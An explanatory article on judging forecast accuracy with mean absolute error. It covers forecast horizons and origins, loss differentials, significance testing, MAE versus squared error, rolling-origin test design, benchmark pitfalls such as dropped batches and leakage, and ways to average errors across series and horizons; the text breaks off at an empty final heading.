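# Comparing forecast accuracy across horizons and test periods with mean absolute error

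## What a table of mean absolute errors contains

Forecasting a time series means estimating its future values from its past ones. The series can be any quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or the hourly load on a power grid. For most series, several methods could work, from copying last year's figures to training a large neural network. Analysts usually choose by running all of them over a past period and measuring how far each forecast was from the actual values. They report the results in a table with one row per method and one column per forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast is). Each cell usually holds a mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast errors, so lower is better.

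The lowest errors in these tables tend to be close together. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (Yu, Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares its training scheme with seven rivals on a standard dataset of electricity-transformer readings. The scheme had an average MAE of 0.391, and the nearest rival had 0.396. Whether a gap of that size is meaningful depends on what was averaged to get each number.

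### From one forecast to one cell

Every forecast has an origin, the last moment whose data the method may use, and a horizon, the number of time steps from the origin to the moment being forecast. A forecast of June sales that uses data up to the end of March has March as its origin and a horizon of three months. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Forecasting* writes the estimate of the value at time $n+h$, given the data up to time $n$, as $\hat{x}_{n+h|n}$, where $n$ is the origin and $h$ is the horizon.

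The forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Authors disagree about which to subtract from which. The chapter *Error measures*, from a textbook on demand forecasting, subtracts demand from the forecast, so that forecasting too much gives a positive error; statisticians usually do the reverse. The choice makes no difference to MAE, which drops the sign. With $y_{t+h}$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of origins, the MAE at horizon $h$ is

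$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left|\,y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h|t}\right|$$

MAE takes the absolute value of each error before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A forecast that is 120 units too high one month and 180 too low the next has a mean error of −30 but an MAE of 150, which is closer to the size of the monthly errors. MAE is in the units of the data, so an analyst has to rescale it before averaging over products that sell in thousands and products that sell in tens.

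In an invented example, a firm wants to forecast the monthly sales of one product and has three candidate methods, A, B and C. It compares them with a baseline, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the sales of the same month a year earlier. At each of 12 successive month-ends (the forecast origins), an analyst uses all four methods to forecast sales one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Each cell below is therefore the average of 12 absolute errors, one per origin, in units sold.

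| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 210 | 228 | 262 | 212.5 |
| B | 148 | 199 | 224 | 271 | 210.5 |
| C | 152 | 203 | 226 | 239 | 205 |
| Seasonal naive | 250 | 250 | 252 | 252 | 251 |

The baseline row is almost flat because the forecast for next March is last March's sales, whether the analyst makes it in February or the previous summer. The small differences arise because the 12 target months shift as the horizon grows. The other methods start with errors about 100 units lower than the baseline's but lose most of that lead within a year. At twelve months, A and B have larger errors than the baseline.

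Method B has the lowest error at three of the four horizons, and many published comparisons would put it in bold for that reason alone. Method C has the lowest average error. It loses to B by 4, 4 and 2 units at those three horizons but beats B by 32 units at the fourth. Counting wins ignores their size, while the plain average treats a unit of error a year ahead the same as a unit of error next month. Neither convention is obviously right for a firm that reorders stock every month and signs its supply contract once a year.

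### How much a benchmark cell averages

Twelve errors per cell is a small number. Cells in the machine-learning literature on long-term forecasting look the same and contain far more. Yu and colleagues write their training loss, a squared error, as an average over input windows, future steps and variables. Benchmark MAE is the same threefold average with an absolute value in place of the square. For $N$ windows, $H$ steps and $C$ variables,

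$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NHC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\,\hat{Y}_{i,h,c}-Y_{i,h,c}\right|$$

Each window has its own origin, so the sum over windows corresponds to the 12 month-ends of the sales example. The sum over steps has no counterpart there, because the 12-month column of the sales table holds errors for the twelfth month only, whereas a benchmark column headed 12 would average the errors for months one to twelve. The word "horizon" is used for both. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines it as the length of the future period a forecast spans, which is the benchmark sense. Readers comparing two tables should check which quantity each one holds, because an average over all steps up to $H$ includes the early steps, which are easier to forecast, and will normally be lower than the error at step $H$ alone.

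The transformer dataset, ETTm1, has seven variables (a transformer's oil temperature and six load readings) recorded every 15 minutes, and Yu and colleagues list a test set of 11,521 steps. Evaluators slide the forecast window forward one step at a time, so at a prediction length of 96 steps (one day), a single cell averages about 7.7 million absolute errors. These errors all come from the same 120 days of the same seven series, and nearly every outcome enters the average 96 times, once for each window that covers it. They therefore provide much less evidence than 7.7 million independent errors would. Benchmark builders also standardise each variable beforehand, so an MAE of 0.391 is an average miss of about 0.4 standard deviations, and readers need the original data to convert it into degrees.

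### The loss differential

At three months, the sales table has 210 for A and 199 for B. From the table alone, the analyst can learn only that the gap is 11 units. To learn more, the analyst needs the loss differential, which is the absolute error of one method minus that of the other for the same origin and horizon.

$$d_{t,h} = \left|e^{A}_{t,h}\right| - \left|e^{B}_{t,h}\right|$$

For A minus B at three months the 12 values, in order of origin, are

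31, 41, 21, 11, −9, −19, 1, 21, 31, 11, −9, 1.

The first value means that A's forecast from the first origin missed by 31 units more than B's. A positive value means B's forecast was closer. The values sum to 132, and their mean is 11, which matches the gap in the table because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means.

The 12 values contain information that the mean does not. B was closer at nine origins and A at three, and the margins ran from 41 units in B's favour to 19 in A's. The leads also came in runs, with B well ahead at the first four origins, A ahead at the next two, and so on. If A had instead beaten B by one unit at 11 origins and lost by 143 at the twelfth, the mean difference would still be 11 and the table could still show 210 and 199, but few people would call B the better method.

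Pairing the errors also removes some noise. Both methods forecast the same months, so an unusual month that neither could have predicted raises both errors, and the increases largely cancel in the difference.

### p-values and confidence intervals

The 12 origins are a sample. If the analyst had started a year earlier, the same two methods would have produced 12 other differences and another mean, perhaps 3 or −6. The firm wants to know the expected loss differential, which is the value the mean would approach over a very long run of origins if sales kept behaving the same way. Statisticians have two standard tools for drawing conclusions about that value from the sample.

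The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. In the sales example, the summary is the mean differential of 11. The model consists of the hypothesis that A and B have the same expected absolute error, and assumptions about how the differences vary and whether neighbouring ones tend to be similar. A p-value of 0.06 would mean that, if the model were true, 6% of such sets of 12 origins would have a mean differential of 11 or more in either direction.

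The p-value of 6% is not the probability that the two methods are equally good. Calculating that probability would require a judgment of how plausible equality was before seeing any data, which the p-value does not include. A small p-value is evidence against the model as a whole, so either the hypothesis of equal accuracy or another assumption may be wrong. The runs among the 12 differences are a reason to doubt any calculation that treats the differences as independent.

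A p-value does not measure the size of a gap either. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten forecasting models on traffic data from the payment platform Alipay. The p-value for the difference between the top two, a small neural network called CrossFormer and a much larger pretrained model called Chronos-2, was about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The paper points out that with 232,200 evaluation results, every pairwise comparison was significant. It then divides the gap between the top two by the gap's standard deviation, gets 0.067, and calls the models practically equivalent. That seems too quick, because the average MAEs were 0.279 and 0.314, a gap of 11%, which is small only relative to how much the gap varied from case to case.

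A confidence interval is easier to use because it is in the units of the table. A 95% interval for the expected differential comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true value 95% of the time, provided its assumptions hold. Equivalently, it is the set of values that a matching test would not reject at the 5% level. An interval from 1 to 21 units around the observed 11 would exclude equal accuracy but include gaps too small for the firm to care about. An interval from −9 to 31 would include zero, but also a gap nearly three times as large as the one in the table, so an analyst who summarized it as "no difference" would be misreading it.

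Misreadings are common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) compiled a guide to them, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but a large share still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the method were used many times, while any one interval either contains it or does not.

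### Absolute error, squared error and what a forecaster should report

Even for a forecaster who knew everything knowable about next month, the best single number to report would depend on the error measure. Suppose sales next month are equally likely to be 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 or 1,600, where 1,600 happens if a large customer places an order. The median is 1,000 and the mean is 1,100. Reporting the median gives an expected absolute error of 160, against 200 for the mean. Reporting the mean gives a lower expected squared error, 65,000 against 75,000 for the median.

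This is true for any distribution. Imagine raising a forecast $x$ by a tiny amount. The absolute error grows by that amount for every outcome below $x$ and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising the forecast therefore helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above $x$, and stops helping at the median. In symbols, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the outcome $Y$,

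$$\frac{d}{dx}E|Y-x| = 2F(x)-1, \qquad \frac{d}{dx}E(Y-x)^2 = 2\,(x-E[Y])$$

The median minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. The median and mean are equal for a symmetric distribution, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters there, but sales are rarely symmetric.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the data and reported the true conditional mean every day. Another, the pessimist, always reported 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician lost on absolute error because it reported the mean. A third forecaster, with the same knowledge, reported the median, which in this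 process is 0.455 times the mean, and had an MAE of 0.86.

*Error measures* gives a more everyday example of slow-selling products, with average sales of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period and counts that follow a Poisson distribution. The median is zero in all three cases, so a forecast of zero in every period has the lowest expected MAE, and a shop that chose its forecasting method by MAE would never restock.

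Squared error, however, is sensitive to single large misses. The same chapter has an example with ten months of demand alternating between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is always off by one. A zigzag forecast that is always half a unit too low has both a lower MAE and a lower mean squared error (MSE). If demand in one of the low months turns out to be 20 instead of 10, the zigzag still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but its MSE is now higher, 11.25 against 9. Whether that one month should reverse the ranking depends on whether it was a recording mistake or the kind of event the forecast is meant to predict.

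The same disagreement appears in the format of published benchmarks. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026), a critique of how the field evaluates methods, includes an illustrative table of results for three anonymous methods from 2025. Its ETTm1 rows are below, with X, Y and Z standing for the methods.

| Steps | X: MSE | Y: MSE | Z: MSE | X: MAE | Y: MAE | Z: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
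| 96 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.351 |
| 192 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.372 | 0.378 |
| 336 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.401 |
| 720 | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.453 | 0.439 | 0.431 | 0.438 |

X has the lowest mean squared error (MSE) at all four lengths. Y has the lowest MAE at all four, and X has the highest, once tied with Z. A paper that reported only one measure could show either X or Y as best at every length, depending on the measure. The variance of the absolute errors in a cell equals its MSE minus the square of its MAE. At 720 steps, this variance is about 0.25 for X and 0.28 for Y, so Y's errors vary more in size, though they are smaller on average.

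Xue and colleagues compared model rankings by MAE and squared error on their own data. CrossFormer came first on both measures and the bottom three models kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed. Chronos-2 fell from second on MAE to fifth on squared error. The model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest squared error in only 54.4% of individual forecasting instances. They attribute the shifts to the weight that squaring gives to large errors. The type of forecast may also matter, since all three pretrained models fell while three of the five networks trained from scratch rose, as one would expect if the pretrained models tended to report medians and the others means.

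Training a method on squared error tends to make it forecast means, while training it on absolute error tends to make it forecast medians. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which researchers train only their own method on absolute error and every competitor on squared error, then compare them all on MAE. The competitors are therefore scored on medians after learning to forecast means. In the sales example, if the firm had fitted A by squared error and B by absolute error, some of the 11-unit gap between them at three months could come from that choice, and refitting A by absolute error might shrink the gap without any change to the method itself.

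## Setting up rolling test periods for a fair comparison

The choice of training loss can make two equally good methods appear to differ in accuracy. So can testing on a few unusual months, or giving one method more history or more tuning than its rivals. Settling the test design before running any method prevents most of these problems and keeps the analyst from drifting towards a test period that favours a preferred method.

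### Horizons, origins and baseline

Suppose the firm in the sales example has eight years (96 months) of monthly figures. The analyst forecasts from each of 12 successive month-ends, a procedure called rolling-origin evaluation.

The first step is to choose the horizons, because they determine how much data the test needs. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) ties short horizons to operational planning, medium ones to budgeting and staffing, and long ones to strategy and capacity. The firm reorders monthly and has a yearly supply contract, so it needs the one-month and twelve-month columns.

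Forecasting up to 12 months ahead from 12 successive monthly origins requires 23 months of outcomes. The first origin is therefore the end of month 73, and the last is the end of month 84, from which the 12-month forecast is for month 96. Months 74 to 96 are the test period, and the analyst uses their outcomes only to score forecasts.

With this design, the one-month column covers months 74 to 85 and the twelve-month column covers months 85 to 96. Methods in the same column are tested on the same months, so comparing them is fair. Comparing columns is harder, because a rise in error from one to twelve months could come from the longer horizon or from a more difficult year. To compare horizons on the same months, an analyst can score months 85 to 96 in every column and move the origins instead.

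The baseline also needs a fixed definition, including the length of its season. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) compared fitted linear models with a seasonal naive forecast on seven benchmark datasets that have regular cycles. The linear models had 21–68% lower squared error. The 68% comes from road-traffic data, for which the baseline repeated the last day's readings for every day ahead, including weekends. Traffic also has a weekly cycle, so repeating the last week would probably have been a much stronger baseline. On exchange rates, which have no stable cycle, repeating the last value beat every linear model fitted.

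### Training, validation and test data

Using the 73 months before the first origin, the analyst fits each method on months 1 to 50 and compares settings on months 51 to 73, the validation data, with the same rolling procedure. Once the settings are final, the analyst refits each method on all 73 months and starts forecasting the test period.

Tuning must not use the test outcomes, because the setting that does best on 12 test origins does so partly by chance. If an analyst tried ten equally accurate versions of A on the test months and reported the best one, A would tend to look better than a single, equally accurate version of B.

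The setting that does best on validation data can do worse on test data. When Ait Yahia and colleagues allowed a wider range of settings on the exchange-rate data, a stronger penalty on large coefficients did best on the validation data, but the test error at 720 days rose from 0.916 to 1.10. They take this as a sign that the validation and test periods differed. Using several validation origins, as the sales design does, gives some protection.

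The boundary between the periods applies to targets. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting several variables together, requires test targets to lie inside the test period but lets the inputs reach back into the validation period, because a forecaster would already have them at the forecast origin. A training example with its origin in month 73 and its target in month 85 would break the rule, since the model would be fitted to a test outcome. The benchmark also computes the mean and standard deviation for scaling from training data alone.

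### Training windows and refitting

As the origin moves forward, the analyst can let the training data grow or keep their length fixed. With an expanding window, the first test forecast uses months 1 to 73 and the last uses months 1 to 84. With a rolling window of 60 months, the first uses months 14 to 73 and the last uses months 25 to 84. An expanding window gives more data for estimating each method's parameters, while a rolling window drops old sales that may no longer resemble current ones. Makridakis and colleagues give three full seasonal cycles as the usual minimum for capturing a seasonal pattern, so a window shorter than 36 months is risky for monthly data. The analyst can use different windows for different methods if they choose them on validation data.

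The analyst also has to decide how often to re-estimate the parameters. Refitting at all 12 origins takes little compute for simple methods but can take a lot for large neural networks. Researchers who use the electricity-transformer benchmarks usually train only once, on the first 12 months. The most recent training data is therefore eight months old by the end of the test period, although the inputs are still up to date.

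The best refitting schedule for a test is the one the firm would follow in practice. If the analyst refits A every month and B only once, part of any gap in their accuracy may come from B's older parameters. That gap is a fair result if the firm could refit B only once a year, but otherwise it is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

Every method forecasts the same targets from the same origins. If one method produces no forecast at some origin, the analyst needs a rule for handling the gap that applies to all methods. Missing forecasts become a bigger problem when a table covers many series.

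### How many origins cover the seasons

With 12 monthly origins, each calendar month is a target once at every horizon. With only six, from the ends of January to June, the one-month forecasts would cover February to July, so a method that forecasts December badly could still rank first. Even 12 origins include only one December at each horizon. Including each calendar month twice would take 24 origins and 35 months of outcomes, leaving 61 months for training and validation.

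Hourly data are harder to test on because they can have daily, weekly and yearly cycles at once. Makridakis and colleagues argue that no single day, week or month is an adequate test of electricity-load forecasts. They list the same weakness in M5, a 2020 retail sales forecasting competition they helped organize, which scored forecasts on a single time window.

The spacing of origins also matters, because origins seven days apart always fall on the same weekday. *CastFSR* (2026), which tests a forecasting system built on language-model agents, evaluates electricity price forecasts from 60 origins spaced 48 hours apart. It uses the same origins for every method and scores the next 24 hours from each. The two-day step covers every weekday in a fortnight, but the Belgian and French tests run only from 4 September to 31 December 2016. They include no spring or summer, and the paper limits its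 conclusions to the selected segments.

Doubling the number of forecast origins does not double the information, because the forecast periods overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made in months 73 and 74 target months 85 and 86, so their forecast periods share 11 months. If a competitor opens next door in month 80, it can spoil every twelve-month forecast made in months 73 to 79. Errors from neighbouring origins therefore tend to be similar, and a test of the difference in accuracy has to correct for this autocorrelation. Spacing the origins a year apart would remove the overlap but leave only one forecast per year, so it is usually better to keep the overlapping forecasts and make that correction.

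### The hourly transformer benchmark

Overlap is much greater in the machine-learning benchmarks. *Informer* (2020) introduced a neural network for long-range forecasting and the transformer data, which cover two years of readings from two Chinese counties. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are the hourly versions. The split is 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The standard code counts a month as 30 days, so the test period has 4 × 30 × 24 = 2,880 hours.

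A test period of 2,880 hours gives $2{,}880-H+1$ windows for a horizon of $H$ hours if the forecast window moves forward one hour at a time and every target must lie in the test period. At most $2{,}880/H$ of these windows, rounded down, can be chosen so that no two share a target.

| Horizon (hours) | Windows | Windows with no shared targets |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 30 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 15 |
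| 336 | 2,545 | 8 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 4 |

At a 720-hour horizon, neighbouring windows share 719 target hours. The 2,161 windows still contain more information than four non-overlapping ones, because forecasts of the same hour from different origins can differ.

The hours also have unequal weight. The first and last hours of the test period each appear in one window, while each hour in the middle appears in 720. About two-thirds of the weight in the 720-hour column falls on the middle 60 days.

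*LaT-PFN* (2024), a paper on a pretrained forecasting model, gives the start of the data as 1 July 2016, which puts the test period between 24 October 2017 and 20 February 2018. The heavily weighted middle runs from late November to late January. The test error would therefore not reflect a model's poor summer forecasts. Testing on a full year would not fix this, because the series lasts less than two years and too little data would remain for learning the yearly cycle.

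Other evaluations use the same datasets but test on different months. The *CastFSR* test on ETTh1 scores 36 windows between 1 February and 24 June 2018, so it shares only 20 days with the standard test period. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) trains on 16 months of the 15-minute series ETTm2, validates on the next four, which are the usual test months, and tests on the last four. The review attributes differences from published results to the split, but the change of test months could explain them as easily as the extra training data.

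### Unequal inputs and unequal tuning

Even with identical test windows, researchers can give methods different amounts of history. The input length, or lookback window, is the number of past steps a model receives for each forecast. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, describe comparisons that mixed input lengths. The simple linear model DLinear used 336 steps, while the Transformers it was compared with used 96. Later papers often fixed 96 for every model, which handicaps models that benefit from long inputs.

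One study reran ten variants of six models on seven standard datasets and tuned the input length, choosing from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. It ran 20 tuning trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon and kept the settings with the lowest squared error on validation data. For models that forecast each variable from its own history, tuning selected 96 steps in only 11% of cases. For models that combine variables, it selected 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases.

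PatchTST, a Transformer that treats each variable separately, had the best average rank, 2.14 out of ten. For the four models tested both ways, treating variables separately beat combining them in 21 of 28 comparisons. On six simulated physical and biological systems with strongly linked variables, combining them won 18 of 24, so the result for the standard datasets does not carry over to all data.

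The study's clearest reversal is on weather data, where Crossformer beats TimeMixer, another model that combines variables, with 96 input steps but loses to it with 336. The study's comparison is not perfectly fair, because some electricity and traffic runs exceeded the available memory and the researchers substituted figures from TimeMixer's paper.

Ait Yahia and colleagues report that lengthening the input from 96 to 720 hours cut the squared error of CycleNet, a small model that stores a repeating cycle, from 0.486 to 0.406 on the traffic data. That drop is larger than the spread among six rival models tested at 720 hours, which ranged from 0.386 to 0.418. An input of 96 hours is too short to contain a full week. On ETTh1, though, the same model did best with 336 hours, so a longer input is not always better.

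Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) examined less visible differences in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Using electricity, weather, traffic and solar-power data, they trained each model three times from different random starting points. In one experiment they added or removed calendar inputs, such as the time of day. In another they added or removed a few parameters specific to each series, in models that otherwise share parameters across all series. They kept hyperparameters (settings such as network size) the same on both sides of each comparison.

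The table gives the MAE at 96 steps for two pairs of models, with the first model's error before the slash. The researchers built the plain Transformer themselves as a simple reference model.

| Ingredient, data and models | Only the first model has it | Both have it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar inputs, solar: iTransformer / PatchTST | 0.243 / 0.268 | 0.243 / 0.246 | 0.256 / 0.268 |
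| Series-specific parameters, weather: plain Transformer / iTransformer | 0.198 / 0.211 | 0.198 / 0.199 | 0.215 / 0.211 |

The original iTransformer uses calendar inputs and the original PatchTST does not. Their MAE differs by 0.025 as released, but by only 0.003 when both use calendar inputs, which is less than the standard deviation of PatchTST's three runs (0.004). In the weather row, the plain Transformer leads by 0.013 when only it has series-specific parameters, and trails when neither model has them. On traffic data, these parameters made the plain Transformer less accurate, raising its MAE from 0.260 to 0.278.

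Moretti and colleagues then tuned all the models and gave them the same kinds of input. They conclude that no model consistently wins, though PatchTST did slightly better on MAE, with the lowest error on three of the four datasets at 96 steps. Its lead over their best simple reference model was only 0.004 on electricity and 0.003 on weather, but 0.015 on traffic. Brigato and colleagues, whom they cite, also found no clear winner under equal tuning.

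The purpose of the comparison determines whether every model should get the same input length. A researcher testing whether a new component helps should keep everything else the same, as Moretti and colleagues recommend. The firm only wants the most accurate forecasts, so its analyst should tune the input length for each method, giving all methods the same options and number of trials. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting both results, which seems right for published benchmarks.

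### Dropped windows and leaked outcomes

Software can change the test set by accident. Programs feed test windows to a neural network in batches, and *Informer*'s code discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in *TFB*, a benchmark of forecasting methods, and Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *TSFLab* that the error influenced the settings of many later studies.

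The number of windows lost by dropping the last incomplete batch depends on the batch size. Of the 2,161 windows at the 720-hour horizon, batches of 32 lose 17 and batches of 128 lose 113. If the windows are in time order, the missing ones have the latest origins, so methods with different batch sizes are tested on different periods. When Ait Yahia and colleagues checked 16 code repositories in September 2026, five still dropped the last batch by default, not counting one that predated the bug report. The developers of xPatch, one of the five, kept the behaviour to match published baselines and reported separate results without it.

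Data leakage, in which a method uses information from after the forecast origin, is usually a bigger danger. Scaling with the mean of the whole series is a mild form. Supplying inputs that nobody had at the time is more serious. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of wind power, where a weather forecast is a legitimate input and the weather that later occurred is not. In the sales example, suppose method C uses planned promotions. If the analyst gives it the promotions that ran in month 96, which the firm planned only in month 94, C's twelve-month forecast benefits from information that the firm would not have had. C's 32-unit lead over B at that horizon could come entirely from this.

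Test data can also leak through pretrained models, because their developers may have trained them on the public series that others use for testing. *Informer* made the transformer data public, so a model trained on large collections of time series may have learned from the test months. *It's TIME* (2026) addresses this with 50 fresh datasets and 98 forecasting tasks, but this works only until developers start training on those datasets too. A live competition avoids the problem because forecasters submit before the outcomes exist, but the results take as long as the horizon to arrive.

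### What to report with the table

Ait Yahia and colleagues ask researchers to report results at a common input length and at each model's best one, to keep the last test batch and say so, and to include the seasonal naive forecast. Moretti and colleagues propose a "forecasting model card" with entries for input length, scaling, outside inputs and which parameters the series have in common. Neither list asks for the test dates or the refitting schedule, and a reader needs both to judge what the errors measure. For the sales example, a complete description could be this short:

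| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test period | Months 74–96, for scoring only |
| Origins | Ends of months 73–84, one month apart |
| Columns | Error for the single month 1, 3, 6 or 12 months ahead |
| Training data | All months up to the origin, with a refit at every origin |
| Tuning | 20 trials per method on months 51–73, including input length |
| Inputs | Past sales only, for every method |
| Training loss | Absolute error for every method |
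| Baseline | Seasonal naive with a 12-month season |
| Missing forecasts | None |

The analyst should also publish the individual absolute errors by method, origin and horizon. There are 4 × 12 × 4 = 192 of them here, and a reader can use them to recompute every cell and loss differential. For large benchmarks, the average error of each window is usually enough and takes little space.

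## Averaging errors across series, datasets and horizons

Most firms sell more than one product, and most benchmarks contain many series. To name one best method, an analyst has to combine errors of very different sizes into one number per method. How the analyst combines them can change which method ranks first.

### Why large series and long horizons dominate

Suppose the firm in the sales example also sells a spare part, in much smaller numbers and with a strong seasonal pattern. The table shows the three-month MAE of methods A and B on both products, along with two possible baselines. One baseline, the last-value forecast, repeats the most recent month's sales.

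| Method | Main product | Spare part | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 12 | 111 |
| B | 199 | 14 | 106.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 250 | 20 | 135 |
| Last value | 200 | 50 | 125 |

B has the lower plain average, even though A's error on the spare part is 14% lower than B's. B's error on the main product is only 5% lower than A's, but that product accounts for 95% of A's total error. With hundreds of products, a plain average would mostly measure accuracy on the few with the highest sales.

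Long horizons dominate the average for a similar reason, because errors usually grow with the horizon and so do the gaps between methods. In the original four-horizon table, C has a lower average error than B only because of the 12-month column.

A plain average is appropriate if a unit of error costs the firm the same in every series. If running out of the spare part is expensive, or if the analyst wants to know which method forecasts better in general, the errors need a common scale.

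### Scaled and relative errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a series' MAE by the average seasonal change in its own history. For a series with $T$ past values and a season of $m$ steps,

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{a},\qquad a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|$$

With monthly data, $a$ is the average change from one year to the next. If it was 230 units for the main product and 16 for the spare part, A's scaled errors are 0.91 and 0.75, and B's are 0.87 and 0.88. A now has the lower average, 0.83 against 0.87.

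The scale $a$ comes from data before the forecast origin. The analyst can instead divide a method's MAE by a baseline's MAE on the same test forecasts, which gives 210/250 = 0.84 for A on the main product. The two measures diverge when the test period is unusual. If a competitor opens next door, MASE rises for every method, but the relative error may hardly change because the baseline's error rises too. However, the relative error depends on the baseline's errors at only a few origins, whereas $a$ averages 61 yearly changes if the analyst computes it from the 73 months before the first origin.

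Some benchmarks divide by the size of the outcomes instead. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the sum of the absolute errors over the sum of the absolute outcomes. It has no units, but high-volume series still dominate it because the division comes after the summing.

MASE and relative errors become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, which happens with slow-selling products and sensors that rarely change. *BOOM*, a benchmark of software-monitoring data, has 663 tasks on which the seasonal naive forecast has zero error, so *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) leaves them out of its table of scaled results.

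### Arithmetic and geometric means of ratios

Once every error is a ratio to a baseline, the ratios can be averaged, but for the two products the method with the lowest average ratio depends on which baseline is used.

| Average of the ratios | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, relative to seasonal naive | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to last value | 0.645 | 0.638 |
| Geometric mean, relative to seasonal naive | 0.710 | 0.746 |
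| Geometric mean, relative to last value | 0.502 | 0.528 |

The arithmetic mean of ratios weights each series' error by one over the baseline's error on that series. The last-value forecast does badly on the seasonal spare part, missing by 50 units, so using it as the baseline gives the spare part little weight and makes A's advantage there count for less.

The geometric mean multiplies the $R$ ratios and takes the $R$-th root. With $E_{rj}$ for the error of method $j$ on series $r$ and $\beta$ for the baseline,

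$$\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R}=\frac{\left(\prod_{r} E_{rj}\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod_{r} E_{r\beta}\right)^{1/R}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every method, so changing the baseline multiplies all the scores by the same number and leaves their order and ratios unchanged. In the example, B's geometric mean is 5.1% higher than A's with any baseline. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks, where engineers divide a machine's running times by those of a reference machine.

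The level of a score still depends on the baseline. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts under planned interventions, compares each model with both a last-value forecast and a linear regression. Every model's improvement was much smaller over the regression than over the last-value forecast, but the models ranked in the same order.

A drawback of the geometric mean is that it does not correspond to any total. It favours A, although A misses by 222 units over the two products and B by 213. If a unit of error matters equally for both products, B is the better choice. The geometric mean and the plain average can also rank methods differently in practice. *A Verifier from the Past* reports that, on the benchmark *fev-bench*, a group of methods for adjusting pretrained models' forecasts improved the geometric-mean score but worsened the plain average of the errors.

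The geometric mean seems the better default for comparing methods over unrelated datasets, because their errors have no common cost. A firm that knows what its forecast errors cost should convert them into money and add them up.

### Weighting the horizons

The same calculation works across horizons. Dividing each error in the original sales table by the seasonal naive error in its column gives these ratios.

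| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.905 | 1.040 | 0.830 |
| B | 0.592 | 0.796 | 0.889 | 1.075 | 0.819 |
| C | 0.608 | 0.812 | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.805 |

A skill score is one minus such a ratio, so the geometric means correspond to skill scores of 17.0% for A, 18.1% for B and 19.5% for C. C still comes first, but its error is now 1.7% lower than B's instead of 2.6%. Dividing by the baseline barely changes the weights here, because the baseline's error is nearly the same at every horizon. C's lead shrinks because the geometric mean depends on percentage differences, and B's 4-unit advantage at one month is a 2.7% improvement on a small error.

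Both averages give the four horizons equal weight, which is wrong for a firm that uses the forecasts only for 12 reorders and one supply contract a year. If a unit of error costs the same in each of these 13 decisions, the one-month column should have 12 times the weight of the twelve-month column. The weighted MAE is then 157.5 for B and 158.7 for C, so B is better. If a unit of error costs twice as much in the contract as in a reorder, the figures are 165.6 and 164.4, and C is better. The choice between B and C therefore depends on the firm's costs, which error tables don't include. A test that averages over horizons needs the same kind of weights.

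In published tables, each benchmark column usually averages the error over all steps up to its horizon, so the first 96 steps count in all four of the usual columns (96, 192, 336 and 720). Averaging the four columns equally puts 48% of the weight on the first 96 steps and only 13% on the last 384. A model with a low four-column average error may therefore be good mainly at short-range forecasting.

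### Missing forecasts

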